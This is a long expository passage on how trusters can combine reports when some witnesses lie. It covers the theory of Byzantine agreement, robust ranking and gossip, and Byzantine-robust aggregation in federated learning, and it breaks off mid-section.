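The definition has two conditions. Let n be the number of witnesses, let δ be a fraction below 1/8, and suppose that linked witnesses report on each other. First, every group of at most 2δn witnesses must be linked to more witnesses outside the group than it has members. Second, any group of at least δn witnesses must have a link to any group of at least n/4. With 10,000 witnesses and δ = 0.01, the first condition applies to groups of up to 200, and the second requires a link between any 100 witnesses and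 any other 2,500.

If honest witnesses outnumber liars by even one, the reports then determine the type of all but at most δn witnesses with certainty. The method starts by joining every linked pair who vouch for each other. Everyone in a joined group is of the same type, because an honest witness vouches only for honest ones, so a liar and an honest witness never vouch for each other.

Suppose that 5,200 of the 10,000 witnesses are honest. Honest neighbours always vouch for each other, so any two linked honest witnesses are in the same group. If the largest honest group had fewer than 5,100 members, the truster could sort the honest groups into two collections, each with at least 100 witnesses and one with at least 2,600. The second condition would then put a link between the collections, but the two honest witnesses on that link would have to be in the same group. So some group has at least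 5,100 members, and a group that large must be honest because liars are a minority. Fewer than 100 witnesses have no link to it, and its members' reports classify the rest. A computer can do all this in time proportional to the number of reports.

With 5,001 honest witnesses and 4,999 liars, the truster can no longer tell whether a group is honest from its size. It may find two groups of about 4,900 that accuse each other, and the liars' group may be the larger. It then has to check which group can belong to an honest majority. Two linked witnesses in different groups never vouch for each other, so two groups with a link between them can't both be honest. The truster therefore looks for a collection of groups that includes the first large group, has no links between its groups, and has more than 5,000 members in total. It then does the same for the second large group.

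Only one of these searches can succeed. Any small group that fits into both collections has no link to either large group, and all such groups together have at most 200 members. By the first condition, these groups have more neighbours than members, and those neighbours fit into neither collection. Fewer witnesses are therefore counted twice than are not counted at all, so the two collections add up to at most 10,000 and can't both exceed 5,000.

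The searches can take a very long time, however. Alon and colleagues prove that deciding whether the reports fit any honest majority is NP-hard when the possible majority is slim, even on well-connected networks. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case. An honest majority of one is enough in principle, but a truster with an ordinary computer needs a larger majority.

These results also assume that honest witnesses are never wrong about each other, which is plausible for computer parts but much less so for people. A customer who had a bad order may think someone who praises the seller is lying, even when both are honest. Alon and colleagues observe that if honest reports are sometimes mistaken, the truster can no longer be certain about any individual, though it may still classify most witnesses correctly.

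### Networks in which a few liars can hide everyone

A poorly connected network is much easier to corrupt. Suppose 40,000 witnesses stand in a circle and each reports on its two neighbours. The corrupt party takes every 200th witness, which makes 200 liars and leaves 200 stretches of 199 witnesses between them. It also takes one whole stretch, for a total of 399 liars, just under 1% of the witnesses. The spaced-out liars accuse both their neighbours. The liars in the corrupt stretch vouch for each other and accuse the spaced-out liars on either side, exactly as the witnesses in the honest stretches do.

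Even if the truster knows that there are at most 399 liars, any of the 200 stretches could be the corrupt one. The truster therefore can't certify a single witness, though more than 99% are honest. Alon and colleagues prove this for every network that falls into small pieces when a small share of its members is removed, including any large network that can be drawn on paper without crossing links. Still, the truster loses little besides certainty, because a stretch picked at random is honest 199 times out of 200. If half the witnesses lied, a random pick would fail half the time.

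*Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2019) measures a network's vulnerability by its critical number m, the smallest number of liars that can stop the truster from certifying even one honest witness. For the circle of 40,000, m is between 200 and 399. If everyone reports only on a central hub, and the hub reports on everyone, m is 2 for any network of five or more. The corrupt party controls the hub and one other witness. The hub accuses everybody and everybody else accuses the hub, so any one of them could be the second liar.

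As long as the number of liars is at most m/2, a simple method finds an honest witness. The truster repeatedly removes pairs of neighbours who don't vouch for each other until no such pair is left. Each removed pair contains at least one liar, so the liars run out quickly. The largest connected group that remains is honest. The method takes time proportional to the number of links, and the truster doesn't need to know m or the number of liars. But the output doesn't show whether the number of liars was within this limit.

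Jin and colleagues consider a corrupt party that has limited computing power and must choose whom to corrupt before anyone reports. Even approximating the smallest number of witnesses it needs to corrupt within a constant factor is NP-hard, assuming the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to spot poorly connected groups in a network. Someone using a simple method to decide whom to trust can therefore do well against liars who could in principle have defeated that method.

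The difficulty of choosing which witnesses to corrupt offers only limited protection. Jin and colleagues also give a fast method that comes within a factor proportional to the logarithm of the network's size of the best choice, and the corrupt party could use it. The hardness result concerns the worst networks, and in many real ones the weak point is easy to see. They give the example of three corrupt institutions, including the president and congress, that nobody outside the three can audit. Computing limits make no difference once half the witnesses are corrupt, because any half will do.

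### The same limit for rankings

Witnesses often compare targets instead of scoring them, as when a customer says which of two hotels was better. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) shows that the same limit applies to comparisons. In its model, each target has a hidden positive score w, and an honest witness prefers target i to target j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). An honest witness therefore prefers a target with a score of 3 to one with a score of 1 three times out of four.

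Rank-Centrality, a standard method, recovers the scores from such comparisons when every witness is honest. If a fixed share of witnesses always vote for the weaker item, though, its error need not shrink as the numbers of items and votes grow. Datar and colleagues add a filter. For each item, randomly chosen witnesses compare it with a set of rivals, and the filter flags witnesses whose vote totals are far from the median. A liar could keep a normal total by overrating the item against some rivals and underrating it against others, so the filter repeats the check for every way of dividing the rivals into two sets, counting votes against one set with the opposite sign. It removes flagged witnesses only when there are too many for chance to explain. If the corrupt share stays below one half by some fixed margin, the error then shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

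The two-worlds argument covers the case where half the witnesses are corrupt. In the first world, half of the items are strong and half are weak. In the second, the strong items are weak and the weak items are strong. The corrupt witnesses in each world vote as honest witnesses would in the other, so the votes look the same in both worlds. A method that succeeded more than half the time in both worlds would sometimes have to give scores close to both true lists, which is impossible because the lists are far apart. If strong items score ten times as high as weak ones, then in one of the worlds the error must be at least 45% of the size of the true scores at least half the time.

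Datar and colleagues tested the filter on 200 items, with 100 witnesses per comparison and 30% of witnesses voting for the weaker item. The filtered ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the true one, compared with 0.15 for Rank-Centrality alone. But they used looser thresholds than the proof does, so these results show how the method did against particular kinds of liars and don't test the guarantee. With the proof's thresholds, the filter would remove nobody until there were about 10²¹ items. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, the filter halved the error when 20% of witnesses reversed the true order, but did slightly worse than no filter when the 20% all followed one arbitrary order.

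### What the argument assumes

The two-worlds argument requires the liars to give a single rival account. When exactly half the witnesses lie, this can take very little coordination. Alon and colleagues give the example of 100 machines that test one another. If 50 are broken and always report the opposite of the truth, swapping the working and broken machines would leave the reports unchanged. With 60 such broken machines and 40 working ones, a truster who knew the numbers could pick out the group of 40. To prevent this, 20 of the broken machines would have to behave differently from the rest. Witnesses who tell unrelated lies about sellers don't produce a convincing rival account, so an honest minority may stand out.

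It also assumes that the truster has only reports. Suppose the truster places one order with the seller who has a success rate of 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. If the order goes well, the truster's odds for the first world over the second increase ninefold. Learning later how past recommendations turned out would break the tie in a similar way.

This argument assumes that the truster has no prior reason to favour either group. If it has good grounds for thinking that the first group is honest with probability 0.8, it can follow that group and be right 80% of the time. Credibility weights are meant to supply such grounds, but weights based on agreement with other witnesses rely on the same testimony.

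Finally, the argument assumes that the truster must give one answer. If two are allowed, the truster can give both lists of sellers, knowing that one of them is right.

Every positive result above assumes that honest witnesses are in the majority or that the liars are few enough for the network. The truster can't confirm this from the reports. When A, B and C vouch for each other and accuse D and E, the first three may be honest and the other two lying, or the reverse. Reports can sometimes disprove an honest majority, since at most one of five witnesses is honest if each accuses the other four. But they can never prove an honest majority, because any set of reports is possible if everyone is lying.

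The assumption that most witnesses are honest must therefore be justified by something other than their testimony, such as how the truster chose them or what it costs to become a witness. If a seller has 40 honest customers and accounts are free, the seller can make half the witnesses corrupt by opening 40 accounts.

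## Why the limit falls to a third when trusters must agree

The limit of one half applies to a single truster who reads all the reports. It falls to one third when a group with no central site must agree on one view, because corrupt witnesses can then tell different members different things. Ann and Ben would need such agreement before expelling a seller together.

Everyone in such a group is usually both a witness and a truster, so n here counts all the participants and f counts the corrupt ones.

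### One report, many listeners

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, studied the problem for groups of computers, some of them faulty. According to an author's note on the paper, engineers had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty one. The assumption is natural because the median of three reports is protected against one false report, but it holds only if everyone takes the median of the same three reports. A faulty computer may send different values to the other two.

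Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold this as a story about generals camped around an enemy city, which is where the word "Byzantine" comes from. The generals communicate only by messenger and must all follow the same plan, although some of them are traitors. Each could announce whether to attack or retreat, and all could then follow the majority. A few traitors could tip that vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. The vote works only if every loyal general counts the same list of opinions, so the generals need a reliable way for one of them to send a message to all the others. It must meet two conditions:

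- All honest recipients accept the same message.
- If the sender is honest, they accept the message it sent.

In a reputation system, the sender is a witness and the recipients are trusters. If the group repeats the procedure for each witness, all honest trusters end up with the same list of reports and can all take its median.

Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that the recipient notices when an expected message is missing. A liar therefore can't interfere with messages between two honest participants. Even under these favorable conditions, agreement is impossible once a third of the participants are corrupt.

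### Three participants and one liar

Suppose Carol reports on a seller to Ann and Ben. Ann hears "good" from Carol, but Ben tells her that Carol said "bad" to him. Ann can tell that one of the other two is lying, but not which one, because either could be framing the other (Roughgarden, 2021, lecture notes). If Ben is lying, Carol is honest and Ann must accept "good". Ann can't distinguish this case from the one where Carol is lying, so she must accept "good" in both. By the same reasoning, Ben must accept the "bad" he heard from Carol. So if Carol is lying, Ann and Ben disagree.

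Lamport and colleagues give this argument but warn readers to be suspicious of it, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument leaves open the possibility that a cleverer series of questions would expose the liar. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) rules this out with a method that only requires copying the participants.

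Suppose somebody has written programs for Ann, Ben and Carol that solve the problem when one of the three is corrupt. Make two copies of each program and connect the six in a ring:

Carol 1 – Ann 1 – Ben 1 – Carol 2 – Ann 2 – Ben 2 – back to Carol 1

Each program has one neighbour with each of the other two names, which matches the setup it was written for. Carol 1 is given the report "bad", Carol 2 is given the report "good", and all six programs run honestly.

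Carol 1 and Ann 1 receive the same messages they would in a group of three where a corrupt Ben ran the other four programs. Carol is honest in that group, so Ann 1 must accept "bad". Likewise, Ben 1 and Carol 2 receive the messages they would if a corrupt Ann ran the other four programs, so Ben 1 must accept "good". Ann 1 and Ben 1 also receive the messages they would if a corrupt Carol ran the other four programs. They are the two honest participants in that group, so they must accept the same report. But they have accepted opposite reports, so no such programs exist.

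The limit also applies to programs that make random choices. The three requirements can't all hold in the same run of the ring, so at least one of them fails with probability one third or more.

### Larger groups

Adding participants doesn't help if a third of them are still corrupt. Suppose a method let nine participants cope with three liars. Ann, Ben and Carol could then each run three of the nine participants' programs. If one of them is corrupt, so are three programs, which the method can handle. Three people could therefore cope with one liar, which the ring argument shows is impossible. Lamport and colleagues use this grouping to prove that coping with f liars takes at least 3f + 1 participants.

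Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics derive both limits, a half and a third, from how liars can imitate honest participants. Suppose 90 participants each start with a verdict on a seller, and the honest ones must keep their verdict if they all start with the same one. Thirty honest participants think the seller is good, 30 honest ones think it is bad, and 30 are corrupt. The corrupt ones act towards each honest group as if they were honest and shared its verdict. Each member of the first group therefore sees 60 "good" and 30 "bad". It would see the same if the 30 "bad" ones were the liars and every honest participant had said "good", so it must settle on "good". The second group must settle on "bad" for the same reason, so the honest participants disagree. Liars who have to tell everyone the same thing can't do this, and they need half of the group to make the false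 verdict as believable as the true one.

Agreement is possible with 3f + 1 participants. In the simplest case there are four participants and one liar. Carol reports to Ann, Ben and Dan, each of them tells the other two what Carol said, and each accepts the majority of the three values they then hold. If Dan is the liar, Ann holds Carol's "good", Ben's "good" and whatever Dan made up, so she accepts "good", and so does Ben. If Carol is the liar and tells Ann and Ben "good" but Dan "bad", all three honestly pass on what they heard, count two "good" and one "bad", and accept "good".

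With more liars, some of those relaying the report will lie about it, so the others have to check each relayed message in the same way. The procedure takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages needed to get one report to everybody grows quickly, from 9 with four participants and one liar to 156 with seven and two, and 3,609 with ten and three. Later methods need far fewer messages, but no method without random choices can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds.

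### Signing the reports

In the ring argument, a corrupt Ben has to run a copy of Carol that reports "good" while the real Carol reports "bad". Ben can do this because anyone can make up a message and claim it came from Carol. A digital signature prevents this. Carol attaches a code to her report that only she can produce, using a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

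Ann and Ben can now settle their dispute. If Carol sends a signed "good" to Ann and a signed "bad" to Ben, they exchange the reports and see that she signed both. They then apply the same rule, such as ignoring Carol. If Ben is the liar, he cannot show Ann a "bad" signed by Carol, so Ann accepts "good".

With more liars, a report can surface too late. Suppose Carol and Dan are both corrupt. Carol signs "good" for everyone and also gives Dan a signed "bad", which he shows to Ann only at the last moment, when she has no time to warn Ben. Lamport and colleagues prevent this by having each recipient add its own signature before passing a report on. With f liars there are f + 1 rounds, and a report that arrives in the last round must carry f + 1 signatures. At least one comes from an honest participant, who will already have sent the report to everyone. Here f is 2, so in the third round Dan would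 need a third signature besides Carol's and his own, and only honest people are left to give it. If Dan shows the report to Ann a round earlier, she has time to sign it and pass it on.

This works for any number of liars. Katz (2021), in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, states that without prior setup, a participant can reliably send one message to all the others only if fewer than a third are corrupt, but if everyone already knows everyone's public keys, the number of corrupt participants f can be anything below the total n. Signatures also reduce the number of links a network needs. Lamport and colleagues prove that the honest participants need only be able to reach each other through honest intermediaries.

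Roughgarden lists the assumptions behind solutions of this kind. The group must be fixed and known at the start, everyone must know everyone's public key, and messages must arrive on time by a shared clock. Participants also need a preset upper limit on f, though some methods work without one, with tradeoffs. An online marketplace that anyone can join meets few of these assumptions by default, and it needs a trustworthy way to link keys to people before signatures are useful.

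Limits on computing power, like signatures, can stop a liar from running copies. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019), the modern reading of the proof is that it holds whenever the corrupt participants can simulate n + f participants. In the ring of six, that means simulating four programs, which ordinary computers can do easily. Proof-of-work systems make everybody spend computing power to take part. This limits how many participants a liar can imitate, so agreement may be possible without public keys.

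### Agreeing on a false report

None of these methods checks whether a report is true. Lamport and colleagues note that when computers read a faulty sensor, a solution can at most ensure that they all use the same reading, even if it is meaningless. They recommend using several sensors, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system, and a way for the computers to agree on what each sensor reported.

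Suppose 60 of 100 witnesses sign a "bad" report on an excellent seller and send the same report to everyone. All the trusters then hold the same list with 60 "bad" reports and reach the same wrong conclusion. The liars never equivocated, so the trusters can't use the signatures to identify them. The limit of one half on what testimony can establish still applies.

This explains two figures that seem to conflict. Katz allows any number of liars when messages are signed, while the author's note on Pease and colleagues' paper requires 2f + 1 participants. One witness's report can be delivered unchanged to everyone however many liars there are. But a majority vote is sure to reflect what honest witnesses saw only if most participants are honest, which takes at least 2f + 1 participants when f of them lie.

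### Settling for close values

Participants may not need identical scores. If Ann believes that deliveries take 4.5 days and Ben believes 4.6, they can usually act together. Lamport and colleagues show that the one-third limit still applies when scores only have to be close. Suppose two honest trusters could always get within 10 points of each other on a scale from 0 to 100. Carol could then report 0 for "bad" and 100 for "good". A truster with a final score of 10 or below would conclude "bad", and one with 90 or above would conclude "good". A truster in between would ask the other and copy its verdict, or conclude "bad" if the other was undecided too. Honest trusters within 10 points of each other can't have scores at opposite ends of the scale, so they would reach exact agreement, which is impossible for three participants with one liar.

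Approximate agreement allows a much simpler method. In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985) propose one in which each participant starts with a number and sends it to all the others. Each then discards the f highest and f lowest of the n values it holds and takes an average of the rest as its new number. They repeat this until the honest participants' numbers are close enough.

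For example, Ann, Ben and Carol think that a seller's deliveries take 2, 4 and 8 days, and Dan is corrupt. Dan tells each of them something different:

| Participant | Starting value | What Dan tells them | Values left after trimming | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| Carol | 8 | 100 | 4 and 8 | 6 |

The honest values were 6 days apart and are now 3 days apart. Dolev and colleagues prove that the gap at least halves in every round if n is at least 3f + 1, so after six rounds it is below a tenth of a day, whatever Dan does. When f is larger than 1, each participant averages only the lowest of the remaining values and every f-th one after it. The gap then shrinks in each round by a factor of at least

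⌊(n − 2f − 1)/f⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 participants and ten liars, the factor is 8.

The method also guarantees that every honest participant's final number lies within the range of the honest starting numbers, because anything Dan says outside that range gets trimmed. But Dan can still influence where in that range they end up. If he tells everybody 0, all three move to 3 days in the first round; if he tells everybody 100, they move to 6. The average of the honest starting numbers is about 4.7.

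With only three participants, the method gets stuck. If Ann starts at 2 and Ben at 8, Dan tells Ann 2 and Ben 8. Ann holds 2, 2 and 8, and trimming leaves her with 2. Ben holds 2, 8 and 8, and keeps 8. Dan can repeat this forever, so Ann and Ben never agree.

Approximate agreement helps most when messages can take any length of time to arrive. A crashed participant then looks the same as a slow one, and Dolev and colleagues cite proofs that exact agreement is impossible even if only one participant might fail and nobody lies. Their method still brings the honest values as close together as desired if n is more than 5f. Out of 100 participants, it tolerates 19 liars, compared with 33 when messages arrive on time.

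### Gossip on sparse networks

In a large network, participants usually talk only to a few neighbours. In *gossip averaging*, each participant repeatedly moves its value part of the way towards its neighbours' values, and if everyone is honest, all the values approach the overall average. Le Caillec and colleagues use gossip to give a network one common ranking without a server. Each voter turns its ranking into numbers, neighbours average their numbers in pairs, and each voter converts the result back into a ranking. With plain averaging, one corrupt neighbour can move a value arbitrarily far, so robust versions trim or limit each neighbour's influence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of trimming to networks of language-model agents.

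Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, work out how many liars any such method can withstand. Their requirement is modest: on average, the honest participants' squared distance from their original mean must be smaller after communicating than before. Two numbers decide whether a method can guarantee this. One is b, the largest number of corrupt neighbours that any honest participant has. The other is the *algebraic connectivity* μ, which measures how hard it is to split the honest part of the network in two. It is 0 if the honest part is already in separate pieces, and equals the number of honest participants if they are all linked to each other. (Formally, it is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that has each participant's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair.) No method can guarantee an improvement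 on every network with given values of μ and b unless

μ > 2b.

If everyone is linked to everyone, μ is n − f and b is f, so the condition becomes n − f > 2f, or f < n/3, which is again the one-third limit.

The proof uses three groups of m participants. Each participant is linked to everyone in their own group and to k members of each other group. One group is corrupt, which leaves 2m honest participants, each with k corrupt neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues calculate that μ is exactly 2k.

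Suppose everyone in group 1 holds the value 2, group 2 also reports 2, and group 3 reports 8. If group 3 is corrupt, the honest participants already agree, and any change would take them further from their mean, so group 1 must stay at 2. But group 1 can't tell whether group 2 or group 3 is corrupt, so it must stay at 2 either way. Now suppose groups 1 and 2 are honest and hold 2 and 8, while the corrupt group 3 reports 2 to group 1 and 8 to group 2. Each honest group sees one other group that agrees with it and one that doesn't, so neither moves, and communicating brings them no closer to agreement.

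The argument holds for groups of any size. With m = 1,000 and k = 10, each honest participant has 1,009 honest neighbours and only ten corrupt ones. But 999 of those honest neighbours are in its own group and can't tell it anything new. Its neighbours outside the group are ten honest participants and ten corrupt ones, so it can't learn what the rest of the network thinks.

The theorem doesn't rule out success on every network with μ ≤ 2b, since a particular network may have other features that a method can use. However, no practical method is known to reach the limit. Gaucher and colleagues' best method limits the pull of any neighbour whose value is unusually distant, and has a guarantee when μ > 4b. In a fully linked network, this means fewer than a fifth of the participants can be corrupt. They tested it on a network of two groups of 13 honest participants who were jointly training a model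 to recognise handwritten digits. Their attack finds the weakest division in the network and pushes the two sides in opposite directions. It disrupted three earlier methods more than older attacks did, while the new method held up well. Even when the guarantee applies, the honest participants may end up agreeing closely on a value away from their original mean, because the corrupt participants can shift the honest average a little in each round of gossip.

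### What trusters have to share

A signed record that all trusters can read removes the one-third limit for reputation systems. If the 100 witnesses who divided Ann and Ben over a middling seller all sign their reports, and Ann and Ben pool them, they can identify the ten who equivocated, because each has signed two contradictory reports. Ann and Ben drop those ten, and both count the honest 48 "good" to 42 "bad". If the ten instead sign only "bad", both count 48 to 52, so they are both misled but still agree.

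The signatures help only if Ann and Ben share their reports. Otherwise, each would hold one validly signed report from each of the ten witnesses and see nothing wrong. Each report must also name the order it concerns, because a customer who was pleased in March and disappointed in June can honestly sign both "good" and "bad".

Two honest trusters who apply the same filter to the same complete record can still reach different scores, even if nobody equivocates, because many of the filters that reputation systems use depend on private information. TRAVOS relies on the truster's own dealings, and the deviation test relies on the truster's current belief. To agree, trusters need to apply the same rule with the same weights, computed only from the record. They can add their own dealings to the record, but everyone else can only treat those as more testimony.

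## Honest disagreement and robust aggregation in federated learning

A signed public record shows who reported what, but not why the reports differ. Most of the bounds so far assumed that the seller treats all honest witnesses alike, so their reports differ only by chance. If the seller serves some customers better than others, honest reports will keep differing however many the truster collects, and the truster has to tell this *heterogeneity* from lying. Much of the mathematics on this problem comes from federated learning.

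In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together while each keeps its data to itself. The model is a long list of numbers called parameters. In each round, a server sends the current parameters to the clients. Each client uses its own data to calculate how the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and sends the resulting list, called a *gradient*, to the server as its update. The server combines the updates into one, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and starts the next round. Some clients may be faulty or malicious.

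A client corresponds to a witness, its update to a report, and the server to the truster. Clients with different data correspond to witnesses with different experiences. No single update is the true one, so researchers aim for the average of the honest clients' updates. When the truster is judging a seller, the equivalent is the average experience of the seller's honest customers. The analogy is imperfect because clients send a new update every round, while a witness usually reports once.

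### Three rules for combining updates

A plain average lets one corrupt client choose the result exactly. Suppose five honest clients send updates with two components each: (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 4), (4, 2) and (5, 6). Their sum is (15, 20). A corrupt sixth client that sends (−15, −20) brings the average to (0, 0), and the model stops learning. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that fixed weights don't help. If the server multiplies each update Vᵢ by a weight λᵢ and adds up the results, a corrupt client n can produce any total U by sending

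(U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

A corrupt client can set a weighted average of the updates to any value unless its own weight is zero, and the server would have to know which client to give that weight. To hit an exact value, the client must know the other updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. A client that doesn't know them can still ruin the average by sending a huge number.

Now suppose there are seven clients, the five honest ones and two corrupt ones that both send (100, 100). The honest average is (3, 4). *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the *coordinate-wise median* and the *coordinate-wise trimmed mean*, which treat each component as a separate list of numbers.

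Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, *Krum*, compares whole updates instead:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it. Here that is 7 − 2 − 2 = 3.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours to get the update's score.
3. Output the update with the lowest score.

The update (3, 4) has squared distances of 2, 5 and 5 to its three nearest neighbours, for a score of 12. The other honest updates score between 17 and 35. The corrupt updates are identical, but each one's score also includes its squared distances to two honest updates, which bring the score to more than 36,000.

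| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | (30.7, 31.4) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (4, 5) |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean (two off each end) | (4, 5) |
| Krum | (3, 4) |

Krum ignores distant updates because two corrupt clients can together defeat a simpler rule, which chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One client sends (100, 100), which pulls the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The other sends that average, (19.2, 20), and the rule selects it because the average always has the smallest total squared distance. Krum resists this attack if n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of corrupt ones. Its proof also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same source.

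### Lies spread over many components

Real updates can have billions of components, which gives corrupt clients more room to hide errors than a single number would. Suppose an update has 10,000 components, and honest clients' values for each component vary independently around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. One client in ten is corrupt and sends a value one standard deviation too high on every component. About one honest client in six is at least that high on any given component, so a filter that checks components one at a time finds nothing unusual.

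Each component of the coordinate-wise median then shifts by 0.14 standard deviations, the same shift that absurdly high reports caused in a list of single numbers. These shifts combine as in Pythagoras' theorem, so the total error is 0.14 × √10,000 = 14 standard deviations. Distance from the centre doesn't identify the corrupt updates either. An honest update typically lies about 100 standard deviations from the truth, because its 10,000 chance errors combine in the same way, and a corrupt update lies exactly 100 away. Krum does worse than the median here. The corrupt updates are identical, so they have the lowest scores, and Krum outputs one of them.

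The liars' updates differ from the honest ones only in direction. If the server added up each update's 10,000 errors, the honest totals would mostly fall between −200 and 200, because positive and negative errors cancel, while each liar's total would be 10,000. The server doesn't know in advance which combination of components the liars will choose, so it has to check them all. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that an estimate that stays close to the median in every direction can have an error of order ε, however many components there are. The error of the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, can grow with √d, where d is the number of components.

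The same gap appears when honest errors don't follow a bell curve and the server knows only that their standard deviation in any direction is at most σ. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the coordinate-wise rules cannot avoid an error of order σ√(εd), while the best rules reach σ√ε. Checking directions takes a lot of computation, so practical methods look for the direction in which the updates vary most and give less weight to those that lie far out in that direction. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues consider one such method, RAGE, too computationally demanding for training large models.

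This problem is smaller in reputation systems because their reports are short. For a hotel review with nine separate ratings, √d is only 3. The attack would matter more if witnesses sent long records, such as a separate rating for each of hundreds of products.

### Honest clients who look like liars

In all these examples, honest updates scatter around a common centre, so distance from it can be a sign of lying. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, show how badly the rules can fail without a common centre, even if nobody lies. Suppose 50 honest clients each send +1 and 51 each send −1. The average is about zero, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1, because they choose a value typical of individual clients and no client's value is near the average.

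Karimireddy and colleagues tested aggregation rules with 20 honest clients and no corrupt ones. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. When every client had a random sample of the data, all the rules reached about 98% accuracy. When the data differed between clients, plain averaging stayed at 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. The models trained with those three rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

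Corrupt clients can make this worse without sending anything suspicious. In the *mimic attack*, they all copy one honest client's updates, so that client counts several times. No filter can detect a copy by its content, since it is identical to an honest update. With five mimics among 25 clients, and data that differed between clients, Krum's accuracy fell to 37% and the coordinate-wise median's to 64%, while plain averaging reached 93%. In a reputation system, corrupt witnesses could do the same by repeating one customer's genuine complaint.

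Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing* as a remedy. The server puts the clients into random groups, averages the updates within each group, and applies a robust rule to the group averages. Since each group mixes different kinds of clients, the averages differ less than individual updates do. With groups of two, the coordinate-wise median's accuracy rose from 80% to 96% when no clients were corrupt, and from 64% to 79% under the mimic attack. But a single corrupt client corrupts its whole group's average. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that the breakdown point falls from one half to one quarter if every corrupt client lands in a different pair.

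Another rule, *centred clipping*, did about as well as plain averaging in both tests. It starts from a guess at the average and pulls in any update that lies too far from it, instead of discarding the update. Unusual honest clients therefore keep some influence, as do dishonest ones. Wang and colleagues show that even if the guess is exactly right, corrupt clients on one side can pull the result away from it. The error grows with both the corrupt share and the differences between honest clients.

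### The error that no rule can avoid

Particular aggregation rules cause only some of this error. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a client whose update looks "weird". The client may be corrupt, in which case the server should ignore it, or it may hold rare and valuable data, and the server can't tell which. They prove that every method must therefore have a squared error of at least the order of εζ², where ζ² is the variance among honest clients, however long training lasts.

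Suppose 80 of 100 witnesses report that a seller delivered in 2 days, 20 report 10 days, and the truster knows that 20 of the 100 are corrupt. The 20 slow reports may be lies, in which case the honest average is 2 days. Or they may come from honest customers overseas, while 20 of the witnesses reporting 2 days are lying friends of the seller. The honest witnesses are then 60 people who waited 2 days and 20 who waited 10, and their average is 4 days. Any single answer is wrong by at least one day in one of the two cases. This remains true if the truster asks ten times as many witnesses, with the same share corrupt, or if every witness places ten times as many orders.

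Researchers measure a rule's error against the variance of the honest reports. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use a *robustness coefficient* κ, for which the rule's result always satisfies

(distance from the honest average)² ≤ κ × (variance of the honest reports).

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's coefficient as the smallest κ for which this holds, and show that no rule has a coefficient below

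f / (n − 2f).

The delivery example reaches this limit. If the 20 slow reports are lies, the honest variance is zero, so a rule with any finite κ must return exactly 2 days. If the slow reports are honest, the same answer is off by 2 days, so its squared error is 4. The honest variance is then 12, and the ratio is 1/3, which matches the formula's 20/(100 − 40).

The guarantees for actual rules are much weaker. For 20 corrupt clients out of 100, the formulas that Wang and colleagues list, and the newer ones that Bareilles and colleagues prove for Krum and MultiKrum, give these upper limits:

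| Rule | Upper limit on κ |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible for any rule | 0.33 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 2.7 |
| MultiKrum (average of the 80 best-scoring updates) | 4.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 7.1 |
| Krum | 7.8 |

Engineers had long preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it worked better in tests, but Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove that it is robust. They also show that the true coefficient is at least 1.6 for Krum and 1.3 for this version of MultiKrum, so neither rule can reach the lowest possible value. Allouah and colleagues get closer by replacing each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours before aggregation (*nearest neighbour mixing*), which brings the coefficients of several standard rules within a constant factor of the lowest possible value.

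### When the breakdown point falls below one half

Honest differences can also reduce the number of corrupt clients that training can survive. The differences between honest gradients usually grow when the model is far from a good solution. Allouah and colleagues describe this with two numbers, G and B, for which

variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)².

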